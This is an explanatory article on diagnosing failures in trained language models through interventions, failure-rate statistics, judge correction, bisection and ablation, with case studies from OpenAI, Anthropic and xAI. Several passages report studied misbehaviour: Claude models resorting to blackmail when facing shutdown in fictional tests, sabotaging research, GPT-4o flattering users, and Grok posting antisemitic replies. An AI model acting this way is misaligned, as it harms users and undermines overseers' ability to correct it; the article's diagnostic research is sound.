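# Finding and Fixing the Causes of Failures in Learned Systems Without Mechanistic Understanding

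## Causes and symptoms in systems that are trained, not programmed

Failure diagnosis in learned systems is the practice of finding out why a trained system misbehaves and changing whatever made it do so. A learned system is one whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data or rewards, together with the prompts and software around it. The usual example is the large language models behind chat assistants and coding agents. Such a model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can trace how they produce most of what it does. Engineers mostly have to repair failures without a mechanistic understanding, which would be an account of the internal computation behind the behaviour. They start from the symptom, meaning the unwanted behaviour as people observe and measure it, and from a long list of things done to the model that might have caused it.

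### How a deployed model comes about

The list is long because developers build a model in stages, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes these stages for a flagship model of 375 billion parameters. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. Pretraining takes most of the computing power and supplies most of the model's knowledge. In mid-training, the model continued learning to predict the next token on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, with longer documents.

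Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses, one marked as better, and makes that one more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a reward signal scores them, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, Verma (2026) writes that SFT gives a model form, preference training gives it taste, and rewards from a program such as a unit test give it judgment.

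The order of training stages varies. The model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The K2-Horizon team started with reinforcement learning for its flagship, training five separate experts in areas such as search and tool use. It then merged their weights into one model and used SFT to fill the gaps that appeared. One stage can also create a failure that another has to correct. Long training on extended tasks left two of the smaller K2-Horizon models prone to getting stuck in repetitive loops, so the team added a brief round of preference training on pairs drawn from the looping outputs.

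The deployed product combines the finished weights with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), retrieved documents, tools, stored memories of earlier chats, and the serving software that runs the model and picks each token.

An engineer can trace a fault in an ordinary program to the line of code that computes the wrong thing, then edit that line. This works for the software that serves a model, but not for the model's weights. Each training step adjusts an enormous number of weights at once in response to a batch of examples, and later steps adjust them again, so no line of code corresponds to "flatters the user". The training code may run exactly as its programmers intended and still produce a model that flatters. An engineer can instead point to an earlier choice, such as a dataset, a reward or a prompt.

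### Cause as whatever changes the failure rate

As a working definition, a factor is a cause of a failure if changing it, while holding the other factors fixed, changes how often the failure occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this idea with a barometer. A low reading predicts a storm because low air pressure produces both, but turning the needle by hand doesn't produce a storm. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(storm | reading is low) is high, but P(storm | do(reading is low)) equals P(storm), where "do" means that somebody set the reading instead of observing it.

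*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to language models. Let *a* and *a′* be two settings of a design choice, such as two data mixtures or two prompt templates, and let Y(*a*) be the outcome that would follow from setting *a*. The effect of the choice is the average difference, E[Y(*a*) − Y(*a′*)]. If Y is 1 when the failure occurs and 0 when it doesn't, this is the failure rate under *a* minus the failure rate under *a′*. Estimates of this difference from usage logs are often wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a company routes harder questions to its larger model, which makes that model look worse in the logs than it is.

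An intervention is good evidence about a suspected cause only if it doesn't affect the outcome by another route. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a useless drug that seems to work because taking it has a placebo effect. Similarly, deleting a suspect dataset before retraining also makes the training set smaller, and that alone might lower the failure rate. A matched control, such as a second run that drops the same number of random examples, accounts for this.

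The definition does not refer to what happens inside the system, and medicine has long acted on causes it could not explain. In the 1840s, women died of childbed fever much more often in the First Clinic of Vienna's General Hospital, where medical students trained, than in the Second, where midwives trained. The difference that mattered was that the students came to the ward from dissecting corpses. Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant physician, first changed the position in which women gave birth, because that looked like the only material difference between the clinics. In mid-May 1847 he began having staff wash their hands in chlorine solution. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recomputed the death rate as 11.3% (2,117 of 18,793 women) between July 1840 and October 1846, and 2.0% (122 of 6,189) between June 1847 and February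 1849. Louis Pasteur cultured the bacterium responsible about thirty years later.

Earlier changes in mortality support the before-and-after comparison. For some months before the handwashing began, another assistant, who seldom took part in autopsies, replaced Semmelweis, and mortality fell to 4.9%. In the first full month after Semmelweis returned, it was 18.3%. Mortality therefore fell when the suspected factor was removed, rose when it returned, and fell again when handwashing removed it. The comparison between the two clinics is weaker evidence, because healthier women found ways to avoid the First.

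An intervention can show that one thing causes another even when the mechanism isn't understood. Semmelweis had a theory about particles from corpses, but his evidence for handwashing was that fewer patients died after doctors began washing their hands. *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (2025) states that "without mechanistic understanding, we cannot distinguish correlation from causation", which is wrong as a general claim.

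### One failure at four levels

A hypothetical furniture shop runs a support assistant. In 30 of every 100 chats in which a customer threatens legal action, the assistant promises a refund that the shop doesn't offer. Without such a threat, it does so in 1 of every 100.

The threat is the trigger, a feature of the input that sets off a failure the model has already learned. Deleting that one sentence from the customer's message usually makes the promise disappear.

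The model has learned a disposition to concede money under pressure. The disposition is there even when nobody threatens anything, and other triggers also bring it out, such as a customer promising a bad review. Engineers can't switch it off directly, so they infer it from behaviour across many inputs and change it through training or work around it with prompts.

The disposition came from training. The SFT data included 4,000 old support transcripts in which human agents, who had authority to make exceptions, paid off customers who threatened to sue. When engineers retrain without those transcripts and the rate falls to 2 in 100, while it stays at 30 in 100 in a matched control, they have found the training factor behind the disposition.

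The transcripts were included because of an organisational decision. The team picked them by customer satisfaction score without checking them against the refund policy, and its release tests contained no angry customers. Checking would have kept out these transcripts and others that taught the assistant to give away free delivery.

All four pass the test of intervention, so which one counts as the cause depends on what the repair is for. A filter on the word "lawyer" acts on the trigger and takes an afternoon to build, but a customer who writes "solicitor" still gets the refund, which usually means the repair has reached only the symptom. For the purpose of repair, a root cause is one early enough in the chain that changing it prevents the whole family of related failures, though engineers dispute whether a single one always exists.

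The same distinction applies to real cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where they faced shutdown. Part of the context acted as a trigger. In a related test on sabotaging research, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers considered three possible causes in training: behavioural training might have accidentally rewarded such conduct, the conduct might have spilled over from other training such as that for capabilities, or safety training might have left a gap. They came to favour the last explanation because nearly all the safety data was plain chat, while the failures occurred when the model was using tools. An absence can be a cause on the interventionist definition, just as a gardener's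 failure to water a plant can kill it, so an engineer who looks only for bad data to delete will miss such causes.

Causes at the organisational level are clearest in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. Before launch, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its other measurements looked good. It launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

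### Necessary, sufficient, joint and redundant causes

A failure does not occur without its necessary causes, while a sufficient cause produces the failure by itself under otherwise normal conditions. Semmelweis held that matter from corpses was necessary for childbed fever but not sufficient, since not every rabbit exposed to it in experiments fell ill. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so for them both kinds of cause are a matter of degree. Removing a necessary cause lowers the failure rate to its background level, and adding a sufficient cause raises it well above that level.

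Some causes may also produce a failure only when they act together. OpenAI's update included several changes, one of which was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the company's early assessment was that the combination may have tipped the model into sycophancy. The post-mortem does not report retraining the model with any one change left out, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

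Causes are harder to identify in cases of overdetermination, where two causes are present and either would have been enough. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) gives the standard example of two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest. The forest still burns if only one match is removed, so asking "would it have happened anyway?" leads to the conclusion that neither arsonist caused the fire.

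Training data can behave like the matches. Suppose two datasets, A and B, both contain transcripts of agents paying off angry customers. The table gives invented failure rates for four training runs, first for a case where either dataset alone teaches the habit, then for one where the model learns it only from both together.

| Training data | Either dataset is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
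| A and B | 30% | 30% |
| B only | 30% | 1% |
| A only | 30% | 1% |
| Neither | 1% | 1% |

In the middle column, an engineer who removes A, puts it back, and then removes B sees no change either time and concludes that the data isn't the cause, when in fact both datasets are. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves the same point for single examples in a simplified model where each example covers one kind of case. Once every kind has at least two examples, the value of each example, measured by leaving it out, is exactly zero.

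The Shapley value seems a fairer score. It averages what a dataset adds over every possible order of adding the datasets. Here it assigns each dataset 14.5 points, half of the 29-point rise. But it also assigns 14.5 points in the right-hand column, where removing one dataset would cure the failure. The score divides responsibility sensibly, but it doesn't show how much data must be removed.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) defines preemption as a case where two routes could each have produced the outcome but only one was engaged. For example, SFT might teach a habit that a later reward would have taught anyway. The model would then still learn the habit after the SFT data was fixed, even though that data originally caused it.

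The NESS test from legal theory works better for shared and redundant causes. It defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions, and *AUDITA* (2026) uses it to audit harm done by groups of AI agents. Dataset A counts as a cause in both columns, because it is sufficient by itself in one and a necessary half of a sufficient set in the other. To apply the test, an engineer removes suspected causes in groups. If the failure disappears when all of them are removed, adding them back one at a time shows which are sufficient alone. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since ten suspected causes would require 1,024 training runs.

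### Where mechanistic work begins

The subject includes methods that take measurements inside a model without explaining how it works, much as a doctor uses a thermometer. As a network processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. If these differ on average between failing and normal answers, an engineer can turn the difference into a score and rank training examples by it.

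Accounts of a model's circuits, the internal parts that together carry out a step of the computation, belong instead to mechanistic interpretability, which *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes as reverse-engineering networks into algorithms, circuits and representations that people can understand. Some work can fall into either category. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looks for activation features that the failures of GPT-2 small have in common. Such a feature serves as a score if it is used to flag likely failures, but using it to explain how the model reached the wrong answer is a mechanistic claim. Studying circuits also does not avoid the problem of redundant causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) shows that overdetermination also makes intervening on neurons one at a time unreliable, so researchers may have to search over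 sets of components.

There is a serious objection to diagnosing learned systems from the outside. Frauen and colleagues point out that two reward functions can produce identical outputs during training but very different behaviour once conditions shift. An engineer might therefore reduce a measured failure rate to zero while leaving in place a disposition to fail on some input that nobody tried. Lemon juice had a similar weakness as a remedy for scurvy. As *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* (Boge and Mosig, 2024) recounts, James Lind's trial gave good evidence that lemons cured the disease, but until the discovery of vitamin C nobody could explain why boiling the juice or letting it touch copper ruined it, and each unexplained failure put the remedy back in doubt. The objection raises the question of whether interventions on prompts,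 data and rewards, with no account of the computation in between, can produce repairs that hold in untested conditions.

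## Reproducing the failure and finding which part of the system produces it

An engineer can learn from an intervention only if they can measure the failure before and after it. The work usually begins with a complaint, often just a screenshot or a remark that the assistant has got worse, so the first step is to reproduce the failure.

### Collecting cases and running them again

A usable case records everything the model received and the conditions in which it answered, including the whole conversation, the system prompt, retrieved documents, tool results, the exact model version and software build, and the sampling settings. The most important setting is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The record also includes the server and the age of the session, because Anthropic has had failures that depended on each.

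Such records can be hard to get. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) explains that when users complained about Claude in August 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that nobody had submitted as feedback. The controls protected users but also kept engineers from the examples they needed.

The engineer then reruns each case many times without changing anything. One passing rerun is weak evidence that the model handles the case reliably, because a model that fails 30% of the time on a prompt will pass a single rerun 70% of the time. It would pass ten reruns in a row only about 3% of the time.

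Cases taken from complaints can also make a useless fix look effective. Suppose a model fails 20% of the time on each of 100 prompts, so that about 20 prompts fail in one pass. An engineer who applies a useless fix and retests only those 20 will see about 16 of them pass, and the fix will look 80% effective. To avoid this mistake, the engineer can rerun the old version on the same prompts and compare the new version's results with those.

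### From a complaint to a rate

To count failures, an engineer needs a definition that sorts each output into failed or not failed. For the furniture shop's assistant, the definition could be "promises a refund that the written policy does not allow", but "is too generous" would be too vague.

If *k* of *n* independent outputs fail, the estimated failure rate is *p* = *k*/*n*, and its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 20 failures in 100 outputs, the standard error is 4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 12% to 28%.

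The standard error of the difference in failure rate between two versions is √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂). Suppose the failure rate falls from 20% to 15% after a repair. With 100 independent outputs per version, the standard error is 5.4 points, so the fall is about 0.9 standard errors, and chance alone would often produce a difference that large. With 1,000 per version, the standard error is 1.7 points and the same fall is about 2.9 standard errors, which chance alone would produce about once in 300 comparisons. An engineer needs about 900 outputs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting such a fall at the usual 5% significance level.

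A test with no failures also needs a confidence interval. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*. A hundred clean chats are compatible with a failure rate of 3%, or 300 bad promises a day for a shop with 10,000 daily chats. The engineer needs 3,000 clean chats to lower the bound to 1 in 1,000.

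### A hundred samples of one prompt

These formulas assume independent outputs, and outputs from the same prompt aren't independent. If an engineer samples 100 responses to one angry customer's message and 60 of them issue refunds, the model's refund rate on that message is about 60%. On another angry message it might be 2%, and sampling more responses to the first message wouldn't reveal that.

Most evaluations fall between the extremes, with several samples of each of many prompts. Let *m* be the number of samples per prompt and ρ the correlation between outputs from the same prompt. ρ is 0 if the prompt makes no difference and 1 if it fully determines the result. The variance of the estimated rate grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 20 prompts, 50 samples of each and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 10.8, so the 1,000 outputs carry about as much information as 93 independent ones, and the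 correct standard error is 3.3 times the naive one. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites a similar gap in 2024 work by Miller, where standard errors that allowed for repeated sampling were sometimes more than three times those usually reported.

The simplest correction is to compute the failure rate for each prompt first, then treat each prompt's rate as one observation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does this and also groups paraphrases with the prompt they restate. In one of its test sets, 195 prompt identifiers reduced to 75 distinct prompts. To estimate a general failure rate from a fixed number of samples, it is therefore better to use more prompts than to sample each one more often. Sampling one prompt many times is appropriate when the question is about that prompt, as when an engineer is trying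 to reproduce a reported case. When two versions are compared, both should receive the same prompts so that differences in prompt difficulty cancel out.

### Checking the judge

Nobody wants to read thousands of chats, so engineers usually give the counting to an LLM judge, a language model that scores each output against a written rubric. The judge also makes mistakes. Let θ be the true failure rate, *s* the judge's sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and *a* its false-positive rate (the share of good outputs it flags). The share of all outputs that it flags is then

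*q* = *s*θ + *a*(1 − θ), so θ = (*q* − *a*)/(*s* − *a*).

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives this correction for the rate of correct answers, and it works the same way for the rate of failures. Suppose a judge flags 90% of real failures and 5% of good outputs. If it flags 20% of all outputs, the true failure rate is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 17.6%. The relative error is much larger when failures are rare. At a true rate of 1%, the same judge flags nearly 6% of outputs, and about 85% of its flags are false alarms. Overall accuracy is a poor check for this problem, since a judge that never flags anything is 99% accurate when 1% of outputs fail.

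To estimate *s* and *a*, people label a set of outputs by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. The set has to include outputs that the judge passed, because checking only the outputs it flagged can't reveal the failures it missed. The number of human labels limits the precision of the result, however many outputs the judge evaluates. In the example, with 100 human-verified failures and 100 human-verified good outputs, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 2.7 points after 1,000 automated judgments and 2.2 points after 100,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reports that most evaluations give the judge's figure without an interval, and provides one that accounts for error from both the human-labeled set and the automated judgments.

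A team that has set a maximum failure rate for release can adjust that limit instead of correcting the measured rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of outputs the judge flags, *a* + (*s* − *a*) × the original limit. A team that tolerates 2% real failures would accept up to 6.7% flagged outputs from this judge, minus a margin for uncertainty.

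Comparing versions can introduce an error that more data won't remove. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction estimated once and applied to two models fails if the judge errs differently on each. A repair can easily cause such a difference. Suppose training leads the shop's assistant to word its refund promises more vaguely, and the judge's sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%. The true rate stays at 20%, but the flagged share falls from 22% to 16%, so the team wrongly concludes that the repair worked. To avoid this mistake, people need to label fresh outputs from the repaired model too.

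### Swapping one component at a time

Once the failure rate is stable, the engineer can test which layer of the product causes the failure by replacing one layer, keeping the others fixed and measuring the rate again.

| Keep fixed | Replace | If the rate changes, suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, prompt, application | The server, hardware type or cloud provider | Serving infrastructure |
| Model version, system prompt, servers | The application, by sending the same messages straight to the model | Surrounding software |
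| Model version, application, servers | The system prompt, with an earlier one | System prompt |
| System prompt, application, servers | The model version, with its predecessor | Weights |

A new model version often comes with its own system prompt and default settings, so switching back to the old model in the product's menu also changes the prompt and settings. The best evidence comes from testing a swap in both directions. If the suspect prompt causes the failure, removing it from the failing product should lower the failure rate, and adding it to a product that works correctly should raise it.

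When two layers may be acting together, the engineer needs to test all four combinations of their old and new versions. If the failure appears only with the new prompt on the new weights, restoring either old version will stop it, so a team that tried only one swap would miss the other half of the cause. If the weights matter, the next step is to compare checkpoints from different stages of training.

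### Searching a history of changes

Often a product that worked last month fails now, after many changes. Bisection finds the change that broke it by repeatedly testing the version in the middle of the remaining history. If that version fails, the first bad change is in the earlier half, and if it works, in the later half. Each test halves the number of candidates, so six tests are enough for 64 changes, while checking one change at a time could take more than sixty. Programmers commonly do this with the command `git bisect`.

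*BISCEPTER* (2026) states that bisection assumes every version before the culprit works and every version from the culprit onwards fails. The search can skip versions that don't run, but a single wrong verdict confines the rest of the search to the wrong half of the remaining versions. *Time Travel* (2025) notes that inconsistent test results remove the guarantee of a correct answer.

Language models' results vary from run to run, so each of the six tests has to measure a failure rate. The shop's assistant fails in 30% of chats in bad versions and 1% in good ones. Running one chat per version would be nearly useless, since a bad version passes 70% of the time. If the engineer runs 30 chats on different customer messages and calls a version bad when at least three fail, the verdict is wrong about 1 time in 500 for bad versions and 1 time in 300 for good ones. The whole search then takes 180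 chats and has at most about a 2% chance of identifying the wrong version. Detecting a fall in quality from 80% to 77% would take thousands of runs at each step, which often makes bisection impractical.

Unreliable tests can make bisection fail in ordinary software. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (2026) reports that only 364 of 1,070 bisection results up to March 2023 from syzbot, an automated bug-finding system for the Linux kernel, included the real culprit. In 80% of the failures, the first thing to go wrong was an unstable reproduction or a misjudged test result. One remedy is to test each version repeatedly until it fails once or passes a set number of times. Another is to keep a probability for every candidate, update it after each run and stop when one candidate reaches 95%.

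Even a well-designed search needs many trials when a failure is intermittent. Picking one change out of 64 takes six bits of information, and a perfectly reliable test supplies one bit. In one vulnerability search in *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU*, vulnerable versions showed the fault in 20.4% of trials. If good versions never show it, each trial supplies at most about 0.12 bits, and a search that must be right nearly every time needs about 50 trials on average.

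Interacting changes cause a different problem, which more runs don't solve. Suppose changes 10 and 40 cause the failure only together. Every version before 40 works, so bisection correctly finds change 40 but doesn't reveal that change 10 is also needed. If either change is enough alone, bisection finds change 10, but undoing it doesn't fix the failure because change 40 is still in place. If someone introduced the failure, repaired it and introduced it again, each search finds only one of those changes.

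Delta debugging, developed by the computer scientist Andreas Zeller, handles combinations by testing sets of changes instead of points in time. Suppose there are eight changes, and 3 and 6 together cause the failure. Applying only the first four or only the last four produces no failure, so the method divides the changes into pairs. No pair fails alone either, so it tries leaving pairs out. The failure persists without 1 and 2, and then without 7 and 8 as well, which leaves 3, 4, 5 and 6. The method then leaves out single changes, which eliminates 4 and 5. It ends with a set, here 3 and 6, from which removing any single change makes the failure disappear. In the worst case, the number of tests grows with the square of the number of changes, and some combinations of changes won't run. Applied to a system prompt, the same procedure finds which lines together produce a failure.

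### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows how hard even the first step can be. In spring 2026, users complained that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Fortune (2026) quoted a senior AI executive at AMD who called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

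| Change | In effect | Layer | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Product setting | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Older reasoning deleted on every turn after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Surrounding software | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| New length limits in the instructions to the model | 16 to 20 April | System prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

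Anthropic deliberately made the first change, lowering the default effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had slightly lowered the model's intelligence and greatly reduced the wait. When users objected, Anthropic added notices to make the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and after more complaints Anthropic changed it back to high.

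The second change contained a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. To make it cheaper to resume an old session, Anthropic meant to clear that reasoning once after an hour without activity. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning, which accounts for the forgetfulness and the odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes that the same error used up users' allowances faster than expected, because each deletion also made the stored copy of the conversation unusable.

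The first two changes overlapped for twelve days. After Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, sessions that had sat idle kept failing until 10 April, so a user might reasonably have concluded that the effort setting was unrelated to the failures. The third change came six days after the second ended. To users, the whole period looked like a single long, uneven decline.

Anthropic began investigating in early March and could not at first reproduce the problem through its tests or its employees' own use. The complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary feedback, and too few employees used the exact public build. The deletion error occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so fresh automated tests never triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also made the problem harder to reproduce, one on Anthropic's internal servers and one that changed how the program displayed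 reasoning. The display change suppressed the error in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public build. The faulty code had already passed human and automated review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Finding and confirming this cause took more than a week.

The third change was an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 was wordy, and released it after several weeks of tests showed no loss in performance. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations on the resulting prompts. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

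This is a behavioural ablation, the removal of one part of a setup to measure how behaviour changes. It located a cause without explaining why a word limit harms code. Anthropic did not name the evaluation or give its size. If the 3% means a fall from 80% to 77%, the engineers would need about 1,500 independent tasks per version for the fall to reach two standard errors, though fewer if they ran the same tasks with and without the line. Picking one drop out of many results also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 evaluations and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, the chance of at least one spurious drop is 64%. However, the drop appeared in both models, and the chance that any of the 20 evaluations would show a spurious drop in both is only about 5% if the errors are independent. The new weights are also an unlikely explanation, since Opus 4.6 scored lower too. Anthropic wrote that the line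 did its damage in combination with other prompt changes, and removing single lines can't separate those combined effects.

Outside evidence loosely fits this account. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, in which Claude shifted from reading code before editing it to editing first. The symptoms match, but session logs alone aren't enough to separate the effects of the effort setting from those of the deletion error. InfoQ also reports that a user found the length instructions still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them, and got better results by countering them. InfoQ treats this as confirmation of the diagnosis, but it is one person's experience without a control. It does give engineers a reason to check that a reverted change is gone from the build that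 users run.

### Anthropic's infrastructure faults of 2025

Seven months earlier, Anthropic had traced another run of complaints to the serving infrastructure. McAllister describes three bugs. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 25 August, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips began to give high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. The third bug was in the step that picks likely next tokens, where two parts of the calculation used different numerical precision. They could produce different results for which token was the most probable, and the software sometimes dropped that token.

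The routing error was hard to see in average accuracy. If the wrong servers lowered accuracy by 20 points, for example, and 0.8% of requests were affected, overall accuracy would fall by 0.16 points, which no ordinary benchmark would detect. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August then raised the share of affected requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. Routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server tended to return to it. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, while on Google's cloud service the error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. Users who called the model broken and users who saw nothing wrong were both describing their own experience accurately. Breaking the failure rate down by server type would have separated the two groups.

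A simple bisection of the change history would not have found the faulty calculation behind the token-picking bug. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related fault. They removed it on 26 August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed a deeper error in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Bisection would have stopped at the removal, because that was the last change needed to produce the failure. The bug also came and went depending on neighbouring operations and on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there anyway. This was a sensible way to protect users, but it leaves open whether Sonnet 4 had the bug.

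The first diagnosis was incomplete. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, listed two issues as resolved. Three days later the company added that the second had also affected another model, Opus 3, and the final post-mortem described three bugs. According to the log, detailed user reports helped isolate the problems.

This post-mortem gives outsiders more to check than Anthropic's later one on Claude Code. It includes shares of traffic, dates for each platform and code that demonstrates the compiler error. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a software engineer, Mike Hearn, who objected that this code only prints its outputs and is "more like a repro case than a unit test". His criticism is fair if the code is meant to prevent a relapse, but a reproduction that other people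 can run is better evidence of a cause than anything in the Claude Code post. Neither post-mortem gives a failure rate for users' actual tasks before and after the repairs.

### Grok's instructions in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, xAI's language model Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler from its account on the social network X, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI explained in a series of posts, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), that an update to the software that feeds the bot had added outdated instructions to its prompt at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The instructions stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot.

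xAI wrote that it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" and found three lines responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post", and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. Together, on xAI's account, they led Grok to match the hatred in whatever thread it was answering. The company deleted the instructions, and stated that the language model underneath was not at fault.

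The explanation is plausible, and a comparison made before it was published supports it. The blogger thezvi noted in *No, Grok, No* that, by all reports, the private version of Grok had behaved normally while the public account had not. If both used the same weights, the difference came from something outside the model. But the public bot also read other people's posts, so this comparison can't show that three lines of text caused the failure.

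The prompt had also changed more than once recently. Fortune (2025) reported a separate edit to Grok's system prompt on the Monday of that week, which told the model to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. thezvi doubted that such an instruction could be enough, was confident that adding it to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have done nothing similar, and presumed that further training had played a part. This was before xAI disclosed the other instructions, so it doesn't address them directly, but it raises the possibility that the instructions triggered something that Grok in particular had learned.

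xAI published the three lines and its reading of their effects. It gave no failure rates, no number of runs, no result for each line alone and no test conversations. Members of a congressional task force pressed for some of this in their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which asked whether tests before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs.

Later that month, xAI explained another fault in its newer model, Grok 4. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the meme about its predecessor's outburst and answered "MechaHitler" (Willison, 2025). This time xAI published the corrected prompt, so outsiders could at least read the change. An informative test for the July outburst would be to run the same hostile threads through Grok and another company's model, each with and without the three lines. If only Grok with the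 lines produced hateful replies, deleting the lines would have removed the trigger but left the disposition in Grok's weights.

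## Changing inputs one at a time to find the trigger

An engineer who has traced a failure to the weights or the system prompt can look for its trigger by changing the input and keeping everything else fixed. The basic tool is the minimal pair, two inputs that differ in a single feature. If the failure rate differs between them by more than chance would explain, that feature is a cause.

### Minimal pairs, deletions and paraphrases

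When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked the model dozens of rewrites of a similar question, 20 times each. The table shows a selection.

| Question | Share of "no" answers |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Does 2+5 equal 7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
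| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
| 2+5=7? | 0% |

The last row shows that the model can do the sum. The rows with "correct" and "true" mean the same thing but get opposite answers, so asking the model to check a claim is not enough to cause the failure. With 20 samples, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, but chance can't explain a gap between 0% and 100%. Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern of syntax or formatting across the whole list. An engineer can therefore know several edits that stop a failure and still be unable to describe its trigger in general terms.

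The list also contains "Is 2+5≠7?", which got a "no" every time, but "no" is the right answer to that question. An edit that changes the right answer also changes which answer counts as a failure.

For a long input, the engineer can delete parts until the failure stops, then restore the suspect part to see whether the failure returns. This is the same delta debugging that works on system prompts. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a guide to investigating worrying behaviour in models, describes an example from Hopman and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs when it faced deletion. The rate fell to 18% after the researchers removed an instruction telling the model to analyse its situation and what that implied for its goals.

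Deleting a passage also shortens the input, and length alone can affect the model's behavior. Murray and colleagues studied an open model, Tülu 3, that had learned to deny true statements about who invented what. Putting example conversations before the question made these denials rarer, even when the examples showed an assistant denying things. Replacing the passage with neutral text of the same length is therefore a better control than deleting it.

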